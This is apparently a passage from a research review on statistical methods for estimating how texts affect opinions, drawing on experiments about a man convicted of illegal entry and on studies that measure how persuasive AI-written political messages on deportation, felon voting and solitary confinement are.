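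Egami and colleagues also show that the categories researchers find in texts can depend on who happens to receive the treatment. They imagine an experiment in which four people write answers and two are randomly chosen for treatment. With the treatment, persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals and persons 3 and 4 about polarization. Without it, persons 1 and 2 would write about taxes and persons 3 and 4 about immigration. If persons 1 and 2 are treated, the researchers see only morals and immigration, and make two categories. If persons 3 and 4 are treated, the researchers see only polarization and taxes. The other four possible assignments produce all four subjects. Since each assignment may lead the researchers to measure something different, we can't ask whether the method is right on average over repeated assignments.

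The remedy is to split the sample:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a test set, half and half unless there is a reason to do otherwise.
2. Use the training set to read texts, try out as many versions of *g* as seem useful, and check that the labels match the texts.
3. Fix *g* and the plan of analysis.
4. Apply them to the test set, once.

In the example with 20 useless features, the researchers would test only the most promising one on the test set, where its chance of looking significant is back to 5 percent. Using half the data makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error about 41 percent larger. Researchers also can't change *g* after looking at the test set. Egami and colleagues had to run their illegal-entry experiment again when some of their labels turned out not to fit.

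In that experiment, the texts were people's explanations of their answers, so text was the outcome. To show how to study text as a treatment, the researchers used 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and examined which features made a company respond on time. Companies were more likely to respond on time to detailed complaints and less likely to do so when the complaint was about a debt collector. But the complaints were not randomly assigned, and people who write detailed complaints may also be better at pursuing them. The example shows how to carry out the procedure but provides little evidence about persuasion.

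### When the rest of the text is left out

Imagine 100 passages in favour of deportation, half of which mention a crime. Of the 50 that do, 40 are angry. Of the 50 that don't, 10 are. Support for deportation averages 50 points after a calm passage without a crime, a mention of crime adds 2 points, and anger adds 5. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Angry | Calm | Average over all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
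| Mentions a crime | 57 (40 passages) | 52 (10 passages) | 56 |
| No crime | 55 (10 passages) | 50 (40 passages) | 51 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | **5** |

A researcher who codes only for crime finds an effect of 5 points when the true effect is 2. The extra 3 points come from anger, and the size of the error follows a simple rule:

bias = effect of the omitted feature × difference in how common it is = 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3

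If anger put readers off and reduced a text's effect by 5 points, the same researcher would find 2 − 3 = −1 and conclude that mentioning crime backfires. Adding more readers wouldn't correct the estimate in either case.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, turn this into a general method. They divide a text X into a focal part, a(X), which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and everything else, which they write aᶜ(X). The **isolated effect** is the effect of the focal part averaged over the same mixture of surrounding text in both conditions:

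isolated effect = E[ Y(1, aᶜ) − Y(0, aᶜ) ], with aᶜ drawn from one fixed distribution

In the table, the fixed distribution could be that of all 100 passages, half of which are angry. The averages are then 54.5 with a crime and 52.5 without, which gives the correct difference of 2 points. Lin and colleagues call the uncorrected difference of 5 points the natural effect. It describes what happens when people read crime passages as writers actually write them, anger included, rather than the effect of the crime alone.

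When features interact, the isolated effect depends on the distribution of texts it is averaged over, so researchers always need to state which texts they used. Suppose mentioning crime added 4 points to an angry passage and nothing to a calm one. The isolated effect would be 2 points over all 100 passages, half of which are angry, but 3.2 points over the 50 that mention a crime, 80 percent of which are angry.

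To estimate it, the researchers combine a prediction with a correction:

estimate = average of (predicted stance with the feature − predicted stance without it) + average of weight × (actual stance − predicted stance)

For a text that has the feature, the weight is 1 divided by the probability that a text with those surroundings has it. For a text that lacks the feature, the weight is minus 1 divided by the probability that a text with those surroundings lacks it. Ignoring the sign, the 80 typical passages in the example (angry with a crime, calm without) get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the 20 unusual ones get 1/0.2 = 5. The unusual passages count for more because they help separate the effect of crime from the effect of the anger that usually accompanies it. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are correct.

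This only works if the description of the surrounding text includes everything that matters. No description does, so Lin and colleagues put a limit on the damage:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting people's stances, and ν measures how large the weights are. C_Y and C_D stand for how much the missing information would improve the predictions and the weights, and the researcher has to assume values for them. In the example ν is 2.5. If predictions typically miss by 20 points, which is plausible for opinions on deportation, the limit on the bias is 50 × C_Y × C_D points. An effect of 2 points could then be entirely due to bias once C_Y × C_D reaches 0.04, so very little missing information would be enough to put it in doubt. Asking for people's views beforehand and analysing the changes would help, because changes vary less than the views themselves. With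 a typical miss of 8 points, the threshold rises to 0.1.

A description of the text can be too detailed. If a computer can nearly always predict from the rest of the text whether the feature is present, some probabilities come close to zero and their weights become enormous. In the extreme case, all 50 passages about crime are angry and all 50 others are calm. If the average scores are 57 and 50, no statistical method can divide the 7-point difference between crime and anger. Separating the two effects requires new passages, such as calm ones about crime.

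Lin and colleagues tested the method on two problems where they knew the right answer. In the first, they used real Amazon reviews but simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words plus random noise. The estimates moved closer to the true effects as they used more categories to describe the surrounding text, from two up to nine. The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. All of the estimates were compatible with the trial's result, but they were too imprecise to rule out no difference between the drugs. Neither test measured changes in readers' views on a policy.

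### Using the numbers inside a language model

Researchers need two passages that are identical except for the crime, but Imai and Nakamura warn against relying on a language model to write them. A model learns which ideas occur together in ordinary writing, so an instruction to change one idea can change others as well. For example, instructing a model to mention a crime may also make the text angrier.

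The researchers' own method uses lists of numbers that a model calculates while producing a text and that readers never see. These lists, called the model's **internal representation**, or R, determine which words come out. For Llama 3, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, the researchers used the 4,096 numbers that belong to the last word or word fragment of each text. If they turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words, R completely determines the text. R then contains, in some form, every feature of the text, including those nobody thought to code.

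The researchers can't just adjust for R itself. It also contains the feature they are studying, T, so no two texts would have the same R and a different T. They train a neural network to compress R into a summary, f(R), that predicts people's answers as well as R does once T is known:

E[Y | T, f(R)] = E[Y | T, R]

They call the summary f(R) a **deconfounder**. They use it to estimate how likely each text is to have the feature, then combine predictions and weights as Lin and colleagues do. They deliberately learn f(R) before estimating that probability, because a network that learned to predict the feature and the answers together would put T back into the summary.

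The crucial assumption is **separability**, which means that a writer can change the feature without changing the other things that influence readers. Changing "He is a doctor" to "She is a doctor" leaves the profession the same. But changing "Mr. Park" to "Mrs. Park" in "Mr. Park loves his children" also changes "his" to "her", so the title isn't separable from the pronoun. Passage A has a similar problem, because removing the break-in leaves no story. It is also hard to write about a murder without frightening anyone. "Mentions a violent crime" is therefore probably not separable from "describes a threat", though "mentions a crime" may be separable from length.

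Imai and Nakamura used a simulation to show what happens when the assumption fails. Llama 3 wrote 4,000 biographies of imaginary politicians, and a formula generated the readers' ratings, with a true effect of between 10 and 20 points. When the feature was military experience and the other influences were quite different from it, an unadjusted comparison was off by 3.6 points and the new method by 0.3. The researchers then chose a feature and another influence that shared most of their vocabulary, such as "college", "senator" and "elected". In this case the new method was off by 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the unadjusted comparison, and its 95 percent confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Many of the estimated probabilities were close to zero, which was a warning sign.

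The method also works on texts that people wrote, because a model can be told to repeat them word for word. The researchers applied it to an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which 1,886 people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. It estimated that military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods that learn their own description of the text gave −4.3 and +45.7, and the second is hardly believable on a 100-point scale. The true effect is unknown, so the Hong Kong experiment is a better check, because the themes in each of its texts were chosen at random. There, the new method estimated 6.2 points for 2019 and 2.0 for 2020, compared with 5.2 and 2.7 in the original analysis, but its 2020 interval included zero.

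Readers may also disagree about whether a feature is present. Some would say that a passage about illegal entry already mentions a crime. Imai and Nakamura therefore divide the feature's effect on stance by its effect on the share of people who notice it. If mentioning a burglary raises support for deportation by 2 points and raises the share who say the text mentioned a crime from 10 to 60 percent, the result is 2/0.5 = 4 points. This is the estimated effect on people who notice a crime only when the burglary is included. The calculation assumes that the burglary has no effect on people who don't notice it, which is doubtful because people can react to a detail that they can't report later.

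Of these approaches, random assembly and adjustment by internal representation have been tested with real readers, but on texts about Hong Kong and political candidates. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Imai and Nakamura studied texts about deportation or prison, though this could be done with existing material. GPT-4's internal numbers aren't public, but researchers could have an open model repeat the deportation messages that GPT-4 wrote for Hackenburg and colleagues, and use that model's internal numbers instead. Without such an analysis, a difference in effect between two machine-written messages can be attributed only to the texts as a whole. This matters especially for tailored messages, since a model that is given a reader's age and party may change the arguments as well as the wording.

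## One sentence about a criminal record and views on prison and deportation

The experiment that most directly covers both prison and deportation began as part of a telephone survey in 2000. People wrote the case description, and a language model was used only to analyse the answers in 2025, so the experiment can't show whether AI-generated text persuades anyone. It does show that a few facts about one man change the punishment people suggest for him, though that isn't the same as changing their views on policy.

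### A man convicted of illegal entry

In *Measuring Public Perceptions of Appropriate Prison Sentences*, Cohen, Rust and Steen (2002) studied what sentences Americans thought right for particular crimes. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how serious a crime was, but people who rate one crime as twice as serious as another don't necessarily want twice the sentence. A few researchers had asked about sentences directly. Peter Rossi and Richard Berk, for instance, described federal crimes and had people choose between probation, a shorter or longer prison term, and the death penalty. People who chose prison also gave the length of the term.

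One objection to such surveys is that respondents can demand a long sentence without giving anything up. Cohen and colleagues therefore added some questions with built-in limits, such as which of two offenders should spend the next year in the only free cell, but the illegal-entry question had no such limit.

Both versions described a 28-year-old single man, a citizen of another country, convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one, he had "never been imprisoned before". In the other, he had served two prison sentences of more than a year each, one for a violent crime, and the government had already deported him once.

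Federal law treats the man differently in the two versions. A first illegal entry is a misdemeanour under Title 8 of the US Code, with a maximum of six months in prison. Returning after deportation is a felony, with a maximum of 20 years for people with the most serious records. Egami and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, stress that the man breaks the same law in both versions, and the description does read that way. The second version also combines three things (repeated imprisonment, violence and an earlier deportation), so the experiment can't show which of them people reacted to.

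### Why it took three rounds

| Round | Date and method | Participants | Who explained their answer | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000, telephone | 1,300 | Only those who rejected prison | 10 |
| 2 | June and July 2017, online | 1,299 | Everyone | 8 |
| 3 | September 2017, online | 1,094 | Everyone | 11 |

In the first round, interviewers asked whether the man should go to jail, then asked only those who said no to explain why. This can produce a false result. Suppose 100 people hear each version, and 15 in each group would let the man stay in the country whatever his record. If 60 people reject jail for the man with a clean record, those 15 are 25 percent of the people asked why. If only 30 reject jail for the man with a violent past, the 15 in that group are 50 percent. The violent record would seem to double support for letting him stay, although that support was equal in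 both groups.

For the second round, Egami and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked everyone whether the man should go to prison, then asked them to write at least two sentences explaining why and what the government should do with him. They planned to sort the answers into three categories: prison, deportation and permission to stay. They had set aside half of the data for testing, and some answers in that half didn't fit any category. By then it was too late to change the categories, so they ran the experiment again.

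In the third round, two members of the team labelled the topics independently and agreed on a final set before looking at the test half. They also excluded people who had taken part in the second round, and moved a question that checks attention so that it came before the case description. (Dropping people who fail a check placed afterwards can bias the comparison in the same way as uneven dropout.)

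### How a topic model turns answers into numbers

The researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same answers, instead of paying people to read and classify every answer. Their version, the structural topic model, comes from *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2014), by Roberts, Stewart and colleagues.

The model treats each answer as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The expected share of a word in an answer is

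share of word *v* in answer *d* = θ(*d*, 1) × β(1, *v*) + θ(*d*, 2) × β(2, *v*) + …

where θ is how much of the answer belongs to each topic and β is how often that topic uses the word. In an invented example, a "deportation" topic uses "deport" for 20 percent of its words and "law" for 2 percent, and a "punishment" topic does the reverse. An answer that is three-quarters deportation and one-quarter punishment should then use "deport" for 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 2 = 15.5 percent of its words, and "law" for 6.5 percent.

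The computer has only the words to work from, so it searches for the values of θ and β that best account for all the answers together. Researchers then read each topic's most common words and most typical answers to name it. The effect of the criminal record on a topic is the average θ among people who read about the record, minus the average θ among those who didn't. If the deportation topic takes up 18 percent of the first group's answers and 12 percent of the second's, the effect is 6 percentage points. These percentages are shares of what people wrote, so the share of people who want deportation could have risen by more or less than 6 points.

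Roberts and colleagues tried the method on a different immigration experiment, in which Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson encouraged some participants to worry about immigration and asked others simply to think about it. A topic about crime, jobs, welfare and taxes made up 28 percentage points more of the answers from the group encouraged to worry (90 percent interval 23 to 33). Two research assistants had already coded the same answers by hand, and their coding also showed an effect. So the method can detect a large difference that human readers see too.

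A topic model has weaknesses as a measure of views on punishment. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "prison, not deportation" from "deportation, not prison". "Prison" is among the ten most common words in six of the 11 topics from round three, including the one that the researchers named "No prison, deportation". The topic shares in each answer also have a fixed total, so adding a sentence about the man's violent past reduces the share of other topics, even if the person's opinion on them is the same.

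The topics can also change with the sample. Egami and colleagues fitted the model 100 times to random subsets of 13,246 political blog posts. The results were reasonably stable with 5,000 posts and less so with 1,000. In round three, they used half of the answers, only about 547, to find topics, but these were all about one man, which should make the topics easier to find.

### What people wrote

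In the first round, only people who opposed prison explained their views. Some said that the man wanted a better life or had a right to freedom, and others said that his crime wasn't violent. Several topics were about deportation, and two of these included a practical reason (crowded prisons, or the expense of keeping him).

The answers in the third round covered a wider range. In two of the 11 topics, respondents favoured letting him stay, with limited punishment and help in one and rehabilitation instead of prison in the other. In two more, they were undecided, saying in one that the punishment should depend on the circumstances and in the other that they needed more information. Five topics were about removing him: deportation in general, deportation to save money, deportation without prison, a short time in jail followed by deportation, and sending him back. The last two were about punishing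 him to the full extent of the law and about the danger of a repeat offender.

People who read about the criminal record wrote more about maximum punishment, deportation and sending the man back. People who read that he had never been in prison wrote more about letting him stay and about the circumstances of his case. Egami and colleagues call the effects large and show them in a chart with 95 percent intervals, but don't list the figures. The test half had about 270 people per version, so if a topic's share typically varies by 15 points from one answer to another, the margin of error on an effect is roughly 2.5 points either way.

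The first and second rounds had results in the same direction, although each round covered different topics. The published article omits the second round's results because of the poor labels, but an earlier version includes them. Agreement between a telephone sample from 2000 and two online samples from 2017 is better evidence than any one sample alone, particularly because the first round has the selection problem described above.

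### The 2025 reanalysis

Ratkovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference*, returned to the third round with a method called context augmentation. It used 1,034 written answers, 518 from people who had read about the criminal record and 516 from people who hadn't. The language model was FLAN-T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is small by current standards. The procedure has six steps:

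1. Give the model the version of the case that a participant read, together with the participant's answer, and ask why the person gave it.
2. Use the reply to generate a piece of text that could come before the answer and another that could come after it. Together they form a context with a gap in the middle.
3. Put other participants' answers into the gap. For each one, have the model calculate the probability of those words appearing there.
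4. Average each answer's scores over contexts from the group that read about the record, then over contexts from the other group, and subtract the second average from the first.
5. Compare the two groups of participants on this difference.
6. To make sure that no answer is scored in a context made from itself, split the data in half and score each half only in contexts from the other. Repeat with 25 random splits and average the results.

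The scores are logarithms of probabilities, because the probability of a whole sentence is tiny. The two answers below are real, but the scores are invented.

| Answer | Version read | Score in "record" contexts | Score in "no record" contexts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is a repeat offender who didnt learn a lesson" | Record | −30 | −33 | +3 |
| "This man entered the country illegally, breaking the law." | No record | −28 | −29 | +1 |

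A difference of 3 means that the model assigns the first answer about 20 times as much probability in the "record" contexts (e³ ≈ 20). The second answer also scores higher there, by 1, perhaps because those contexts suit any answer about breaking the law. Subtracting this general advantage leaves 3 − 1 = 2. If the two groups had written the same kinds of answer, the result would be close to zero.

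The real result was very far from zero. Ratkovic reports a test statistic of 858.49 for the new method, with one degree of freedom (the number of separate differences being tested). The topic model gave 18.62 with ten degrees of freedom. To compare them, the paper converts both to *z*-scores, which measure distance from zero in standard errors, and gives 37.24 for the new method and 3.83 for the topic model. These don't follow from the formula that the paper cites, the Wilson–Hilferty approximation:

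*z* = [(*T*²/*d*)^(1/3) − (1 − 2/(9*d*))] / √(2/(9*d*))

Here *T*² is the test statistic and *d* is the degrees of freedom. With the reported statistics, the formula gives about 18.5 for the new method and 1.7 for the topic model. The new method still has by far the stronger result. But the topic model's result is much closer to the borderline than 3.83 suggests, since chance alone would produce a statistic of 18.62 or more about 4.5 percent of the time. (A joint test of ten differences can also miss a strong effect on two or three topics, so this doesn't contradict the separate effects that Egami and colleagues found.)

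The *t*-statistic rose from 14.1 in the run with the fewest contexts, one for every ten answers, to 29.4 in the run with the most, five per answer. Both runs used the same participants and answers, so only the precision of the measurement had changed. These numbers don't measure how much harsher people became.

A clear difference between the groups' answers also doesn't have to be a difference in severity. Suppose everyone in both groups wanted the man deported, but those who knew about his record added "again". The method could easily tell the groups apart, although nobody's preferred punishment had changed. The real data show something similar. In one of the answers that did most to separate the groups, the respondent opposed prison because of the cost and suggested possible deportation. That answer scored 0.129, not far below the 0.177 for the answer about a repeat offender. Ratkovic also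 checked that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, but used lists of items such as animals and cities, which are easier material than opinions about punishment.

The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence that the two groups wrote different things, but the evidence that they wanted different punishments still comes from the topics and from reading the answers.

### A new case or a new view on policy

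A harsher answer about the man with a violent past may be a reasonable response to new information. Someone who believes that the government should deport violent offenders and let most other people stay will answer the two versions differently without changing that belief. But at least one participant did not think the record mattered, and opposed prison because "he did not commit a violent crime in this offense".

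A simple calculation shows how far apart a judgement of one case and a view on policy can be. Suppose a woman's support for deportation is 90 out of 100 for an illegal immigrant with a violent record and 30 for one without, and she thinks that 10 percent have such a record. If her general view is the average over everyone she has in mind, her support for deporting illegal immigrants is

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36

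The vignette could raise her answer from 30 to 90 while her view on the general policy stays at 36. A text can change the general figure in two ways. It might convince her that 30 percent have violent records, which gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48. Or it might change her principles, raising her support for deporting people without a record from 30 to 43, which also gives about 48. Her answer to a single question about deportation wouldn't show which had happened. If the text gave her a false crime rate, correcting it might bring her back to 36, but a correction would make little difference if her principles had changed.

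An equivalent test of machine-written descriptions would need to separate the facts from the wording. Researchers could write two sets of facts, one with a criminal record and one without, and have both people and a language model turn each set into many short descriptions. The researchers would have to check the model's versions for unintended additions, such as a more threatening tone. If participants were harsher after reading the machine-written descriptions than after reading human ones with the same facts, the cause would be the wording. Separate versions for the violent conviction and the earlier deportation would also show the effect of each, which the original test could not do because it combined them.

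All participants could then read the same description of a second man, who has a clean record, and judge him. If those who had first read about a violent offender were harsher towards the second man too, the effect would have spread beyond the facts of the first case. Researchers could also ask participants, before and after, about deportation policy and how many illegal immigrants have violent records, which would help show whether their principles or beliefs had changed. They should also ask how many months the man should spend in prison, not just whether he should go.

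Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups on a 100-point scale, assuming the answers have a standard deviation of 25. That is roughly as many people per group as took part in the whole third round. A language model could help classify the written answers, but it should be a different model from the one that wrote the descriptions, and people who don't know which version each participant saw should check a sample of its classifications.

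## Single AI-written messages on the border, felon voting and solitary confinement

A short text not tailored to its reader is the simplest kind of argument a campaign could get from a language model. The largest test of such texts is the 720-message experiment, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 Americans from Prolific. It included one question on immigration and two on punishment. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results.

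The messages on the border and solitary confinement argued for the harsher position, and those on felon voting argued for the more lenient one. The other seven issues, such as Medicaid work requirements and the electoral college, were unrelated to immigration or punishment.

### Who read which message

Of the 24 models, 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained these further on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, so that differences in training wouldn't obscure the effect of size. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were then the leading commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

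The computer assigned each participant to one of the ten issues. It then put 75 percent of participants in a group that read an AI-written message, 5 percent in a group that read a human-written one and 20 percent in a control group that read nothing. For each person in the AI group, it drew a model size class, then a model from that class, then one of that model's three messages on the issue. For a single issue, such as felon voting, the assignment was roughly as follows.

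| Group | People per issue | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 520 | none |
| Human-written message | 130 | 130 |
| Small models (14, up to 7 billion parameters) | 487 | 12 |
| Medium models (6, from 9 to 40 billion) | 487 | 27 |
| Large models (2, about 70 billion) | 487 | 81 |
| Commercial models (2, size unknown) | 487 | 81 |

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated effect of a message has a typical error of about 7 points with 12 readers and still about 3 points with 81. The experiment is therefore good at estimating averages across messages but poor at identifying the best of the 720.

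Participants then answered four questions about their issue, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 188 people dropped out after passing the attention check. The dropout rate was highest, at 2.17 percent, among readers of the smallest model's messages, which were often incoherent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this was only eight people.

### From 720 estimates to one average

The analysis had two stages. In the first, the researchers compared each message's readers with the control group for the same issue, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. In the second, they combined the 720 estimates in a meta-analysis, a method that researchers normally use to pool the results of different studies. It gives precise estimates more weight. It also allows for the fact that all messages on an issue share one control group. (If the control group for felon voting happened to be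 unusually hostile to it, every message on felon voting would look better than it was.)

In simplified form, the second stage fits this equation:

effect of a message = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln size − average ln size) + issue + model + message + chance error

The main result is that a message from a model of average size moved people 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for (95 percent interval 4.07 to 7.48). A point is one hundredth of the scale.

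The second number, 1.26, is the gain in points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or each time size is multiplied by about 2.72. Doubling a model's size therefore adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase, such as from 7 to 70 billion parameters, adds about 2.9 points, while adding another 63 billion parameters after that adds only about 0.8.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the commercial models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This is better support than their equation, which alone doesn't justify "barely" because 2.9 points is half of the average effect.

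The researchers also tried other curves. The best-fitting one flattens sooner than the logarithmic curve and implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over one with 300 billion. A power-law curve, which flattens later, would allow gains of perhaps 5 points for the largest models they considered. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average errors were 1.40 for the best-fitting curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. These errors are close, so although the data clearly show that the gains from larger models were shrinking, it is much less clear how soon they would stop.

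### Why messages varied more than models

The last terms in the equation describe how far effects differ between issues, between models and between individual messages, after allowing for chance error.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Share of the three variances |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 3.42 | 65 percent |
| Issue | 2.32 | 30 percent |
| Model, beyond its size | 0.98 | 5 percent |

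Two messages on the same issue from the same model would typically differ in their true effects by about 3.9 points, while switching to another model of the same size would typically change the average effect by 1.1 points. If effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the messages on an average issue from an average model have effects between 2.4 and 9.2 points, and about one in 20 has no effect or shifts views the opposite way. Testing one message from each of two models is therefore a poor way to tell which model is more persuasive.

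The choice of model still matters, because the 0.98 covers only the differences between models that remain after the equation accounts for size. By the same equation, a model with 300 billion parameters scores 4.7 points higher than one with 7 billion, which is more than the typical gap between two messages.

The 3.42 also reflects more than the quality of the arguments. Some messages from weak models were off topic or argued for the wrong side, which widens the spread. The spread also widens if a model writes well about one issue and badly about another, such as the border and felon voting, because the equation has no separate term for that difference.

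A campaign can benefit from variation between messages if it can tell which ones are persuasive. With a standard deviation of 3.42, the best of five messages would on average be about 4 points more persuasive than a typical one. People seem to be poor at picking out the best one. In two of the three experiments in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, by Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel and colleagues, some participants read a message that another person had picked as the most persuasive of five AI-written ones. These messages were only 0.94 points more persuasive than unselected ones (95 percent interval from just below zero to 1.88). The topics and models were different, so the comparison with 4 points is rough, but it suggests that a campaign would have to test messages on real readers to get most of the benefit.

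### The three issues separately

Neither the 2024 preprint nor the published article gives a separate number for border restrictions, felon voting or solitary confinement. The preprint has a chart with a line for each issue, but its text discusses only two. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average effect was relatively small for affirmative action and much larger for veterans' healthcare. They suggest that people are easier to persuade on issues that get less attention. If so, people should be harder to persuade on the border than on solitary confinement for juveniles, but this is only a guess.

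The average effect was 5.77 points, with a standard deviation of 2.32 between issues, so roughly 95 percent of issues like these should have average effects between 1 and 10 points. All three effects were therefore probably positive, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the messages for harsher policies worked better than the message for a more lenient one.

The researchers' survey data are public, so anyone could calculate the three averages. Each would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the averages for two issues would have to differ by around 3.5 points to be statistically distinguishable.

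Even a clear gap wouldn't show that harsh arguments are more persuasive than lenient ones, because the harsh and lenient messages are about different subjects. A fair comparison needs messages for and against the same policy. The instructions also differ in wording. The one on the border asked for an argument that the US "should adopt" more restrictions, which is easy to follow. The other two said "should not deny" and "should not ban", and a weak model can easily lose track of a double negative and argue for the wrong side.

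### Deportation, argued both ways

The deportation experiment had that design. Hackenburg and colleagues used messages for and against from GPT-4 and collected others from professional political consultants. In some of its messages, GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of one party without naming that party. The sample was balanced between Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how much further GPT-4's messages moved people in the direction argued than the consultants' messages did. A minus sign means the consultants' messages moved people further.

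| Direction of the message | GPT-4 writing like the reader's own party | GPT-4 with no party role |
|---|---|---|
| For deportation | 4.88 points | 3.39 points |
| Against deportation | −1.13 points | −0.07 points |

Only the 4.88 result is firmly established. The 3.39 result is significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neither difference in the second row is distinguishable from zero. Writing like the reader's party didn't make the messages significantly more persuasive in either direction.

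On the other two subjects, vaccine mandates and rigged elections, GPT-4 also beat the consultants when it argued for the position more common on the American right, and roughly matched them when it argued for the one more common on the left. Among Democrats, its lead on messages in favour of deportation was 8.43 points, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*. Length is unlikely to explain GPT-4's advantage, since the consultants' messages were slightly longer on both sides.

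These results compare GPT-4 with the consultants, not with the control group, so they don't by themselves show that AI moves people towards deportation more easily than away from it. If the consultants' messages had moved people 1 point towards deportation and 7 points away from it, GPT-4's would have moved them about 5.9 points in either direction, and the lopsided result would come entirely from the consultants' weak case for deportation. The article shows the effects relative to the control group in a chart but doesn't list the figures. Its results are good evidence that a campaign for more deportations could have replaced these consultants with GPT-4 and done better, but much weaker evidence about whether people are easier to move towards deportation or away from it.

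### Did larger models argue better or just fail less often?

In the 720-message experiment, the researchers looked for signs that larger models might be more persuasive because their arguments were better. They examined the messages' length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, and moral and emotional language. None of these features predicted how persuasive a model was.

The researchers also gave each message a crude score out of 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the correct side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 percent of the judgements. GPT-4, which agreed with the human scores 96 percent of the time, then scored the whole set. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. The commercial models scored a perfect 3. Once the researchers adjusted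 for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

Suppose, for example, that every competent message moves people 8 points and every failed one moves nobody. A small model that fails four times in ten would average 4.8 points, and a large one that never fails would average 8. The large model would look more persuasive even though its successful messages were no better. A model that never fails couldn't improve any further by failing less often.

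In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that size appears to help "only to the extent" that it improves performance on this basic task. In the published article, they are more cautious and call the score a potential mediator, meaning a step through which size may have its effect. They give this caution two reasons. They didn't plan the analysis in advance, and they assigned people to messages at random but couldn't assign size or competence to models. Something unmeasured that also improves with size could explain both the higher scores and the larger effects.

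The score also can't detect differences in the quality of the argument beyond basic competence, because a dull but competent message gets the same 3 out of 3 as a brilliant one. Size and score rise together across just 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate, and an effect that stops being significant may still exist. A better test, which the public data would allow, would be to drop every message that scored less than 3 and check whether size still matters among the rest. If larger models still did better, their advantage couldn't be explained entirely by fewer failures.

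The failures are useful in another way. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, a bare statement of the claim moved people as much as GPT-4's arguments did, which raises the worry that reading anything at all might shift answers. The control group in the 720-message experiment read nothing, so it can't rule this out. But the weakest models' texts acted as an accidental placebo, and their readers didn't move. Simply having a text to read is therefore not enough to explain the 5.77 points. (Demand effects remain possible, since a garbled text gives readers less of a hint about what the researchers want.)

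### A sample that leaned left

The participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more female than the country as a whole. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if such people are easier to persuade, the study most likely overestimates all the effects by a similar amount, which wouldn't change the relationship between model size and persuasiveness. Adjusting for party makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make the sample representative.

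This defence works for the question about size but is less convincing for the border and felon voting, where the bias could run in different directions. Many liberals already support voting rights for people with felony convictions, so they have less room to move on that question than on border restrictions.

Other experiments also suggest that the effect of party depends on what the message argues. When Bai and colleagues combined their results on banning smoking in public places and banning assault weapons, AI-written messages had an effect about 5 points smaller among the strongest Republicans than among the strongest Democrats. Participants who already leaned towards the policy also moved further, which suggests that people move most easily in a direction they already favour. But in the deportation experiment, GPT-4's lead over the consultants was largest among Democrats who read the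 case for deportation. A sample with more Republicans might therefore raise one of the three effects and lower another.

### Messages by people

In the 720-message experiment, none of the 24 models did significantly better than the human-written messages, and several did about as well. The human-written messages were a fairly high standard, since the researchers chose ones that an earlier study had found persuasive. But there was only one per issue, and messages vary so much that a different set of ten could have given a noticeably different benchmark.

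Bai and colleagues used many more human messages. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, around the release of ChatGPT. The AI messages came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and none concerned immigration or punishment. Ordinary people also wrote messages for the first two experiments, and the researchers promised $100 for the most persuasive one in the first. Participants gave their views before and after reading, and the control group read about an unrelated subject such as the history of skiing.

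| Policy | Effect of AI-written messages | Effect of messages by ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in public places | 3.62 points | 3.36 points |
| Ban on assault weapons | 1.81 points | 2.35 points |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or voter registration | 3.15 points | not tested |

The small differences between the AI and human columns could easily be due to chance. In the assault weapons experiment, about 94 percent of people who read an AI-written message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the human messages. Readers still rated the AI texts as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human texts as better at storytelling.

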